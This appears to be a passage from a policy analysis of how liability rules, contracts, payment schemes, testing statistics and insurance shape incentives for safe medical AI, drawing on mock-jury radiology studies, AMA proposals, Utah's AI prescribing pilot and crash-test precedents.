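Research on other products suggests that liability can encourage or discourage innovation. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, a study of American manufacturing, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that liability raised research and development spending relative to sales by 15% at the average level of liability costs in their sample. The effect was positive when liability costs were low or moderate and negative when they were very high.

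The clearest evidence that liability can harm innovation comes from medical implants. Around 1990, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients with faulty implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patents on these materials did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials more protection from lawsuits.

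A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to makers of medical software is in a position similar to DuPont's. It may earn very little from each medical product but face a large claim if the software's maker goes out of business. It could respond by prohibiting medical uses, but then makers of useful tools would lose access to the model.

Less liability can also reduce innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that US state caps on malpractice damages for pain and suffering were associated with roughly 15% fewer medical device patents. The effect was largest in fields where malpractice claims were common, probably because healthcare providers had less reason to buy devices that prevented injuries.

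Patents and research spending do not measure safety, and the third study concerns buyers' liability, not developers'. Evidence on small-aircraft accidents is a closer measure of safety. A 1994 law ended most manufacturer liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely after aircraft reached that age, because pilots and owners took more care. Shavell's model predicts this kind of response when victims can do a lot to prevent accidents. The aircraft finding is a poor guide to diagnostic AI, because patients can't inspect the software.

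The vaccine evidence is also mixed, since shielding makers from lawsuits did not lead to more trials for measles, mumps and rubella. Together, these studies support moderate liability more than immunity or unlimited liability, but none measures how AI developers respond.

### Useful products that nobody sells

In Shavell's basic model, the injurer receives the whole benefit of its activity. A medical AI developer usually receives only part of the benefit, so full strict liability can stop sales that would help society. Suppose each use of a diagnostic tool brings $60 of benefit, costs $10 to provide and causes $15 of expected harm, for a net gain to society of $35. If an insurer fixes the developer's fee at $20, the developer loses $5 per use under full liability and withdraws the tool.

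The developer in this example would also pay for the harms its tool causes without getting credit for most of the harms it prevents. A higher fee would solve this problem without reducing the penalty for harm. Reducing liability would also keep the tool on the market, but would give the developer less reason to make it safer. The better remedy depends on whether the insurer can recognise a valuable tool and pay for it.

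Withdrawing the tool is sometimes the right result. If the expected harm were $55 instead of $15, each use would cost society $5 more than it was worth. Under negligence, a developer that had taken every required precaution would still sell the tool and make $10 per use, because patients would bear the remaining harm. The argument for strict liability is strongest for uses with large hidden risks and little benefit, and weakest for uses that replace dangerous or unavailable care.

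### How contracts shift the cost

A contract can change a developer's incentives even if the law makes it fully liable. The developer can limit how much a customer may claim from it, or require the customer to indemnify it, which means reimbursing it for what it must pay others. Suppose the developer in the $50 million example agrees with a hospital group to bear the first $5 million and leave the rest to the hospitals. The $1 million precaution now saves the developer only $200,000 in expected liability, so it has no reason to pay for the precaution itself.

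But the hospitals would save $1.8 million. If they could verify that the developer had taken the precaution, they could pay it any amount between $800,000 and $1.8 million to do so, and both sides would gain. Without that check, the developer might accept the money and skip the work. Shifting liability to a customer therefore does much less harm when the customer can check what it is buying. The shift can even improve safety if most of the risk comes from how the hospital uses the tool, for example if staff ignore the instructions on which patients it suits.

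The new EU directive prevents contracts from limiting an injured person's rights, so a patient can still sue the developer. But it lets a small software firm and the maker of a larger product agree that the maker won't reclaim damages from the firm. This protects small suppliers but weakens their financial reason to prevent defects.

The AI LEAD Act would make waivers and unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable between developers and the businesses that use their AI, and between either of them and consumers. The Future of Life Institute proposes voiding business contracts that shift an advanced AI developer's liability to others. A complete ban would also prevent a hospital from getting a lower price by accepting a risk that it can control better than the developer can. A narrower rule could let the hospital take on the cost of its own misuse while the developer kept the cost of defects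 in the model.

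## Do payment and liability rules reward real human oversight?

A contract can move the cost of errors from a developer to a hospital. A developer can get a similar result by designing its product so that a clinician approves every output. Her review protects patients if she has the time, information and authority to catch errors. But if she has to approve 200 outputs an hour, she has 18 seconds for each. Her approval then mainly settles who is responsible when an output is wrong, even though the log of approvals looks the same as it would if she were able to catch errors.

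### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over it, and that this protects the technology. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft.

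An Alabama lawsuit over a death suggests how a developer can benefit from a licence that leaves final medical decisions to doctors. Because of such a licence, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

A clause like that takes almost no effort to write, but a screen that helps clinicians catch errors takes engineering work. Once customers bear the cost of errors, the developer has little reason to build such a screen unless customers pay for it.

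Public opinion and some official guidance also put responsibility on the clinician. Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA) told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools. According to the AMA, a federal antidiscrimination rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The developer, or a large hospital system with enough data, could check whether a tool works less well for one ethnic group, but a doctor who sees a few dozen outputs a week has little chance of noticing.

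### Reviewers with too little time

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The advice improved performance overall, but experts sometimes gave up correct estimates for wrong advice, with an automation bias rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors worse, because experts in a hurry relied more heavily on the wrong advice.

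The experiment was small and online, so the effect in a working laboratory could be quite different. But it suggests that a hospital can't judge oversight by checking whether a reviewer was present, or even whether AI improves the reviewer's average result.

Reviewers may also lose skill as they rely on AI. Pennic (2026) reports in *AMA Survey* that over 80% of physicians now use AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, and that 88% are concerned about skill erosion. If they are right to worry, a rule that requires a human reviewer will protect patients less over time.

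### Mock juries and missed diagnoses

Courts have set few precedents on physicians who follow or reject AI advice, so researchers have turned to mock juries. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an early experiment with 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a treatment, the physician accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. They showed no similar leniency toward physicians who rejected a recommendation of unusual care and gave standard care instead.

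In a study in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who misses an abnormality. The study had two groups, of 652 and 682 participants, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* One group read about a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage, and the other about a missed lung cancer that killed the patient. In every version, the radiologist reported no abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error rates. The percentages below come mainly from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

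| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Using AI made no clear difference when the software also missed the abnormality. When the software flagged it, support for the patient was 23 percentage points higher for the bleed and 15 points higher for the cancer than when the software missed it too. About 130 people read each version, so the margin of error on these differences is roughly 11 points, and their direction is much more certain than their size.

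Participants had some reason to judge the radiologist more harshly, because ignoring a correct warning can be careless. But whether it is careless depends on how often the software raises false alarms. When participants learned that half of the software's flags were false, support for the brain-bleed patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells radiology software. Telling participants the error rate also helped radiologists when the AI had missed the bleed. If the software's negative results are rarely wrong, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see. Bernstein told Brown University, in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that the percentages made participants "more radiologist friendly".

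A later experiment by Bernstein's team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects malpractice risk. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with AI, and reached the same wrong conclusion (AJMC, 2026). Participants were more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, a difference of almost 50% according to Penn State Health News in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability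 perception* (2026).

Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result lets a radiologist form her own opinion, and NICE's committee on fracture software suggested doing this. The law might reward a useful habit here. But participants read only that the radiologist had looked twice, and a hospital's records could show two readings even if the first took five seconds.

Participants in these experiments read short descriptions with less detail than a real jury would get, and they heard no expert witnesses. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of verdicts, but the studies may still influence settlements if lawyers expect real jurors to react similarly.

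### When agreement is the safer choice

Suppose software flags a possible bleed on a scan that looks normal to the radiologist, and one such flag in 2,000 is correct. If she dismisses a correct flag, the patient has a one-in-five chance of suing her for $1 million. If she loses 72.9% of those cases, each dismissed flag costs her $73 on average, before insurance. A second scan takes $60 of her time and costs the patient's insurer $600. Ordering it costs her less than dismissing the flag, so she orders it, although the total cost of $660 is more than the $500 of harm it prevents on average.

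If jurors knew the software's false alarm rate and she lost only 48.8% of cases, dismissing the flag would cost her $49, and she would do better to trust her own judgement. Bettelheim reports Bernstein's concern that doctors will practise "defensive medicine", ordering scans and exams mainly to protect themselves. Under fee-for-service, the hospital also earns money from the additional scan, so payment and liability both favour ordering it.

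Fear of lawsuits should weaken a radiologist's check on the software's false alarms more than her check on the disease it misses, because she takes little legal risk by reporting a tumour that the software missed. It isn't clear how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false flag and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment, because the radiology experiments tested only missed diagnoses.

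Developers can take advantage of this by making their software flag more scans. Suppose lowering the cut-off catches one more bleed in every 1,000 scans but adds 80 false flags. The developer has one fewer miss to answer for, while radiologists have 80 more flags to dismiss and bear the blame if they dismiss a correct one. Publishing error rates would partly counteract this incentive. Hospitals that expect to defend their radiologists in court have good reason to ask for those rates before they buy.

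### The AMA's proposals

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework for dividing liability among the companies that develop clinical AI, the health systems that deploy it and the physicians who use it. Liability would depend on "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm", as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Developers would be responsible for what they design, health systems for where and how they deploy the AI, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

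The AMA's reasoning is close to Elish's. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control much of how it is developed and deployed. The AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

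In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. If an organisation requires doctors to use a product, the AMA wants that organisation or the vendor to be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data, Bettelheim reports.

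Doctors who can't be sued have less reason to check the AI's work. The case for holding the developer liable instead is that the developer controls the design and can fix an error once for every hospital. Whether that benefit outweighs the weaker checking depends on how many errors doctors could realistically catch.

Suppose a tool makes 100 harmful errors in 100,000 scans, and each uncaught error costs $50,000. The developer can halve the errors for $600,000. Checking every scan costs $500,000 in doctors' time. The table shows the total cost, including harm, for a doctor who has time to catch 60% of errors and for one so rushed that she catches 10%.

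| Precautions taken | Doctor catches 60% | Doctor catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Doctor checks | $2.5 million | $5.0 million |
| Developer improves the tool | $3.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Both | $2.1 million | $3.35 million |

If review is effective, the best result requires both the developer and the doctors to take precautions. A liability shield that led doctors to stop checking would raise the total cost from $2.1 million to $3.1 million. If review is nominal, the checks cost more than they save, and it is better to make the developer liable and let the doctors spend their time on something else.

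The AMA's condition that doctors use a product "as intended" could preserve some of their incentive to be careful, depending on who writes the instructions. A developer could tell doctors to verify every output against the full medical record, knowing that few have time to do so. Doctors who skipped the step would lose their protection and again take the blame for the product's errors. To prevent this, a law could require the developer to show that clinicians can follow its instructions at a normal workload.

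A liability shield for doctors could also leave patients with nobody they can successfully sue. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, warns that patients may struggle to prove that an AI product was at fault or to get information about how it works. If a law protects doctors without making it easier to bring claims against developers, patients lose compensation and developers gain little extra reason to improve their products. The AMA's argument therefore depends on the proposed insurance and disclosure rules.

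The groups' positions mostly match their interests. The AMA represents doctors. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### An eye exam without a reviewer

No clinician reviews a diagnosis from the autonomous eye exam IDx-DR before the patient receives it, so there is no clinician to blame for an error. Its developer has accepted liability for the system's performance when clinics use it properly. Long before its 2026 proposals, the AMA had a policy that sought to make developers, not physicians, liable for errors involving autonomous AI, according to MedTech Dive.

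Accepting liability gives the developer a financial reason to improve accuracy that the billing code does not. Suppose the system performs 100,000 exams a year on patients of whom 20% have the disease, and misses 13% of cases. Suppose also that only one in 500 of those 2,600 misses leads to a successful claim, because later exams often catch the disease in time. At $200,000 each, claims would cost about $1.04 million a year, or $10.40 an exam. Reducing the miss rate to 5% would save the developer $640,000 a year, while clinics would collect the same fee for each exam. If a doctor had to sign each report and bore most of the liability, most of that saving would go to doctors or their insurers.

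This example may not extend far beyond eye screening. The exam looks for a specific disease that usually develops slowly, which makes the cost of errors fairly predictable. A company whose software rules out strokes would find it harder to make the same promise, because a single missed stroke could lead to claims of several million dollars. Any company can also keep such a promise only as far as its assets and insurance cover the claims.

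### Who pays for a careful review?

Medicare's fee for a reading with assistive AI includes the clinician's work, but the fee is the same whether she studies the image or immediately accepts the software's result. Philip Bernard, a physician quoted in the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, wants a doctor "actively engaged" in any clinical decision. Two minutes of a doctor's time per decision, at $360 an hour, would cost $12 million for every million decisions.

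The double reading that helped radiologists with mock jurors has the same cost. A radiologist has to read every scan without AI first, since she doesn't know which ones the software will flag. Suppose this adds two minutes per scan, worth $12. If one scan in 50,000 leads to a $1 million lawsuit over something the AI flagged, and double reading cuts her chance of losing from 60% to 40%, it saves her an average of $4 a scan. A radiologist who earns a fixed fee per scan then has no financial reason to do it unless the first reading takes less than 40 seconds, which may be too little time to find much.

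The double reading may still be worthwhile for patients if it catches enough errors. An insurer could pay a supplement for each recorded second reading, but it would then be paying for the record, whether or not the reading was done carefully. A hospital could instead give radiologists a salary and a lower daily quota, though it would then need more radiologists for the same number of scans. In Medicare's test of AI-assisted prior authorization, the technology company pays for a clinician to review each refusal. A similar rule for scans would make the AI vendor pay for review time, which would give it a reason to produce fewer false flags and clearer explanations, but also to hurry the reviewer.

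### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying to reduce review costs in stages. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026).

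If each review takes three minutes of a physician's time at $180 an hour, it costs $9, and reviewing the first 500 patients costs $4,500. If the service then treats 500 patients a week and the physician reviews 20 of them, review costs $180 a week, or 36 cents a patient. If the company pays for the reviews, its review cost per patient falls from $9 to 36 cents after the first 500, so it has a strong reason to reach that number quickly.

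Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription, while later review can only limit the damage and help prevent the next one. Relying on later review is a reasonable risk for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but not for a drug whose first dose could kill someone.

Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it makes none with the first 500. The weekly sample of 20 prescriptions is even weaker. If an update caused errors in 1% of prescriptions, finding one would take about five and a half weeks on average, by which time about 27 patients would have received a wrong prescription. Reviewing every prescription for a while after each update would catch such a fault much sooner, for $4,500 a week.

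Many doctors oppose any such expansion. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 called for model legislation to prevent AI from replacing physicians in prescribing. The AMA's governance framework of October 13 is more open to autonomy, as long as evidence supports giving a system authority and the system continues to perform well. A rule that makes checks less frequent after a set number of patients meets that standard only if it also requires good results.

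The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has drafted a bill that would let states license companies to provide care through AI, sometimes without a human supervising each case. If a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, Nonalgorithmic reports. The physician whom the company names as medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs, which avoids making that doctor take the blame for the system's failures. But the bill would also cap non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, for companies in a state's trial programme, giving them less reason to prevent harm during the period when the least is known about their systems. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa this year.

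## Can a buyer verify safety well enough to pay for it?

A buyer has to know how much a clean record proves before it can reward safety. If the physician who reviews Utah's AI prescriptions finds no serious mistakes in the first 500, the AI could still be making a serious mistake in one of every 167 prescriptions.

### How many clean cases are enough?

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* cases is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. If no failures are seen, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is *1 − 0.05^(1/n)*. This is about *3/n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

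*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that a tester needs 299 cases without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 100, and 2,995 to show a rate below one in 1,000. For one in 10,000, the number is 29,956, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A single failure raises that number to about 47,000.

Even a good tool can easily fail such a test. If payment depends on 30,000 cases without a failure, a tool that fails once in 20,000 cases has only a 22% chance of earning it, despite being twice as safe as the target. A tool that fails once in 100,000 cases has a 74% chance. A developer that doubts it can reach that level of safety may not try. Allowing retakes, however, can make the test too easy to pass. A tool that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing each time but a 40% chance of passing at least one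 of ten attempts, so the buyer has to count every attempt.

The test is also expensive. If checking each X-ray takes $12 of an expert's time, checking 30,000 costs $360,000. A hospital that pays $2 a scan for 50,000 scans a year spends only $100,000 a year on the software. Sixty hospitals could share the work by checking 500 cases each, for $6,000 apiece. But 500 cases without a failure at one hospital show only that the failure rate there is below one in 167, so the tool could do badly at one hospital without the combined result showing it.

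Testers can sometimes stop earlier. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that recalculates, as testing proceeds, an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a previously unseen failure. Testers stop when the limit falls below an agreed threshold. The rule of three requires the tester to fix the number of cases in advance, whereas this limit remains valid when checked repeatedly. It covers only new failures, so the buyer still has to decide what to do about the known ones.

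### Updates, new users and shared mistakes

A clean record is direct evidence only about the version that produced it. If a hospital processes 4,000 X-rays between monthly updates and experts find no failure in any of them, they have shown only that the failure rate for that version is below about one in 1,300. Results from earlier versions are still useful if an update changes little, but the buyer can't tell how much weight to give them without knowing what changed.

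A change of users can matter even more. Suppose a tool fails on one in 200 images from portable machines and never on other images. If 1% of the test images come from portable machines, the tool fails once in 20,000 cases. At a hospital where 40% do, it fails once in 500. As Kaur points out, a perfect test result puts no limit on failures in use unless the tester has reason to think the test cases are like those the tool will meet in use.

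Correlated errors reduce the amount of evidence a test provides. If the 30,000 images come in groups of 25 from the same patients or machines, an error on one image makes errors on others in its group more likely. The usual correction divides the number of cases by *1 + (m − 1)ρ*, where *m* is the group size and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 images provide about as much evidence as 8,800 independent ones. The upper bound rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,900, although this is an approximation.

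Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose the software and the radiologist each miss one tumour in 100. Together, they would miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but could miss as many as one in 100 if they both miss the same faint tumours. *R-BED* recommends using the worse figure unless there is evidence of independence. A developer that multiplies the two rates could claim a miss rate 100 times lower than the real one. Testing the radiologist and the software together avoids having to assume independence.

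### Who pays the tester?

A buyer can choose among several kinds of evidence and financial penalty, and a developer can find a way around each of them.

| Instrument | What becomes verifiable | Who pays for the check | How to satisfy it without improving safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden acceptance test | One version's results on cases the developer hasn't seen | The buyer, or several buyers together | Work out from earlier rounds what the cases are like and tune the product to them |
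| Independent certification | Compliance with a written standard on the date of the audit | Usually the developer | Certify a narrow part of the product and choose a lenient auditor |
| Incident reporting | That particular failures happened | A regulator, a charity or the developer | Avoid looking for failures, or attribute them to users |
| Monitoring in use | The error rate in the cases that somebody rechecks | Usually the buyer | Improve only the kinds of case that the buyer samples |
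| Warranty | That a failure defined in the contract occurred | The customer, who has to prove it | Define failure narrowly |
| Withheld payment | Whether the product met an agreed measure by an agreed date | The buyer, or both sides | Cut costs once the buyer has released the money |
| Insurance | What an insurer charges to bear the risk, and on what conditions | The insurer, out of premiums | Improve the paperwork that sets the premium |

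How a tester is paid can affect what it finds. A developer that pays for its own certificate can take its business to a less demanding auditor. Paying testers only for the faults they catch can give them little reason to improve their methods. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem in a model of private regulators. In the model, AI companies adjust their behaviour to the effort that regulators make, so a regulator that invests in better methods finds less unsafe behaviour and earns less. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have detected.

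Incident reports cost buyers little, but they rarely include the number of uses, which a buyer needs to calculate a failure rate. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection, added 148 records between May and July, including one about an internal AI agent at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees. Suppose one developer has ten incidents in a billion uses and another has two in a million. The first has five times as many incidents but 1/200 of the failure rate. A buyer that deducts money for each report also gives the developer a reason to stop looking for incidents. It would do better to penalise developers for reporting incidents late or concealing them.

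### Crash tests and the other side of the car

Car safety shows how closely manufacturers can design cars around a test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by car insurers, crash-tests new models and publishes ratings. By 2012 almost every model did well in its standard frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars still involved only a front corner, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*. So IIHS added a test in which only 25% of the width hits the barrier, on the driver's side.

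IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 models in response to a driver-side crash test, and that nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating. IIHS next ran the same 40 mph crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

| Rating | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 7 | 1 |
| Acceptable | 0 | 3 |
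| Marginal | 0 | 2 |
| Poor | 0 | 1 |

In the worst of the seven, the Toyota RAV4, the crash crushed the passenger's side 13 inches further inwards than the driver's side, and the door opened. Only two of the models looked different on the two sides after engineers removed the bumper covers. Two others looked symmetrical but held up much worse on the passenger's side, a weakness that a buyer inspecting the cars would have missed. The makers may have used stronger or thicker metal on the driver's side.

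The manufacturers hadn't cheated, since IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. But the rating gave them no reason to improve the passenger side too, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in US frontal crashes in 2014.

When IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, the results differed little from those on the driver's side. IIHS attributed this to testing in countries that drive on the left, where testers crash that side of the same models. Nobody else ran the newer test. Hospitals that buy AI could get similar protection by each using a different hidden test set, since a developer that tuned its product to one hospital's images would still have to pass the other hospitals' tests.

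IIHS published its first passenger-side ratings in 2017, for midsize cars. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that none had a poor or marginal structure. The results can't show how much manufacturers improved in a year, because the SUVs were different vehicles, but manufacturers had known since 2016 that a rating might be coming.

The driver-side rating was still useful. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, which could be due to chance. A narrow test can therefore save lives if it resembles real accidents, even while protection on the untested side lags.

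### Software suppliers who vouched for themselves

The US government tried a cheaper approach to software security. In 2022 OMB, the White House office that issued the three AI memoranda, told agencies to get a signed statement about secure development practices, called a self-attestation, from the companies whose software they used. The government's cybersecurity agency wrote a common form, which agencies had to collect before using certain products, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

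If investigators later find that a company skipped a practice it had promised to follow, the agency has the signed false statement as proof. But the signature doesn't show whether the software is secure, because a company can follow every listed practice and still miss a serious flaw.

The second Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026). On January 23, 2026, it withdrew the requirement itself. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), Vought called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, distracted agencies from designing their own checks, and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form or require a list of a product's software components. An OMB official quoted in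 MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* described the aim as moving away from an "over-prescriptive, compliance-based approach".

The attestation had also created some uncertainty for contractors, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

Vought's memo contains no figures on what the form cost or whether security improved, so the approach that replaced it is just as unproven. An agency with security experts can now require a real test instead of a signature, but an agency without them may ask for nothing. A company that sells to 20 agencies could also face 20 different sets of questions. IIHS could check whether its ratings worked by comparing them with road deaths. Without a similar comparison for software, neither supporters nor opponents of attestation can show that they were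 right.

### Warranties and withheld payment

A warranty can reveal quality if the buyer discovers enough of the failures. Suppose two developers are considering promising a hospital $50,000 for every proven failure. The better tool fails once a year and the worse one ten times. If the hospital discovers every failure, the promise would cost the first developer $50,000 a year and the second $500,000, so the second probably won't offer it. If the hospital discovers only one failure in ten, the promise would cost them an average of $5,000 and $50,000 a year, and both may offer it.

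A small developer may also be unable to honour its warranty. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, backs developers' warranties so that customers can recover losses from AI errors. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Munich Re joined the insurer Mosaic in offering AI developers initial cover of up to 15 million euros or dollars for defined performance failures. This backing makes the customer's money safer, but the developer loses less from each failure unless its premium rises. Munich Re describes such cover as suited to frequent, small losses, so it is a poor fit for a tool that misses one tumour in 10,000.

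A buyer can withhold payment without involving an insurer. Medicare's ACCESS programme holds back half of its payments until it has patients' results. A hospital could do something similar with an audit. For example, it could hold back $500,000 and have experts recheck 3,000 randomly chosen cases after a year, then pay the developer only if the experts find no serious failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average payment |
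|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 74% | $370,000 |
| One in 100,000 | 97% | $485,000 |

Reducing the tool's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 is worth about $345,000 to the developer. The next tenfold reduction is worth only $115,000, because an audit of this size can hardly detect it. The contract therefore pays much less for removing rare failures than for removing fairly common ones.

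A developer with a failure rate of one in 10,000 also loses $130,000 on average through bad luck and will probably add that to its price. Because the hospital keeps the money whenever the experts find a failure, the developer has good reason to insist on experts neither side controls. Holding back part of every year's fee would maintain the incentive after the first audit.

### AI insurance in 2026

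An insurer that pays for accidents has a financial reason to find out which products are safe. If it charges every developer $100,000 a year, making a product safer doesn't lower the developer's premium. If an inspection convinces the insurer to charge a safer developer $60,000, that developer saves $40,000 a year.

Many businesses may already have some cover for AI without paying a separate premium, because their ordinary liability policies don't exclude AI. Insurers are now preparing to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has published three exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from general liability policies, another excludes only the defamation-type harms, and the third applies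 to product liability. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

In July, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the Verisk exclusions, but even a Verisk executive who helped write them didn't know how many had adopted them. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the business that uses or sells the AI. This gives the business a strong reason to be careful if it can pay, but if it has few assets, the victims bear the loss.

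Other insurers sell dedicated policies. Armilla AI (2026), which sells cover backed by the Lloyd's insurance market, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January. The company says its policy covers model errors, harmful outputs, failures by AI agents and property damage, and includes an independent evaluation of the system. The limit is small compared with the largest claims. It is less than 2% of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a copyright suit (Tufts Now, *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims*, 2026).

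Data on AI claims are scarce. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, describing "very limited claim activity to date" in October. Allianz's *AI Risk* also describes confirmed losses as limited, although AI rose from tenth to second place in the insurer's 2026 survey of business risks. But *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that confirmed claims understate the true exposure, because an AI error can end up as a cyber or liability claim that nobody labels as AI.

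Lawsuits give a fuller record, but they cover the wrong harms for this purpose. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, and patent and copyright disputes accounted for 23% of cases. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. An insurer that set premiums from this record would reward developers for clearing copyright but learn almost nothing about harms such as missed tumours.

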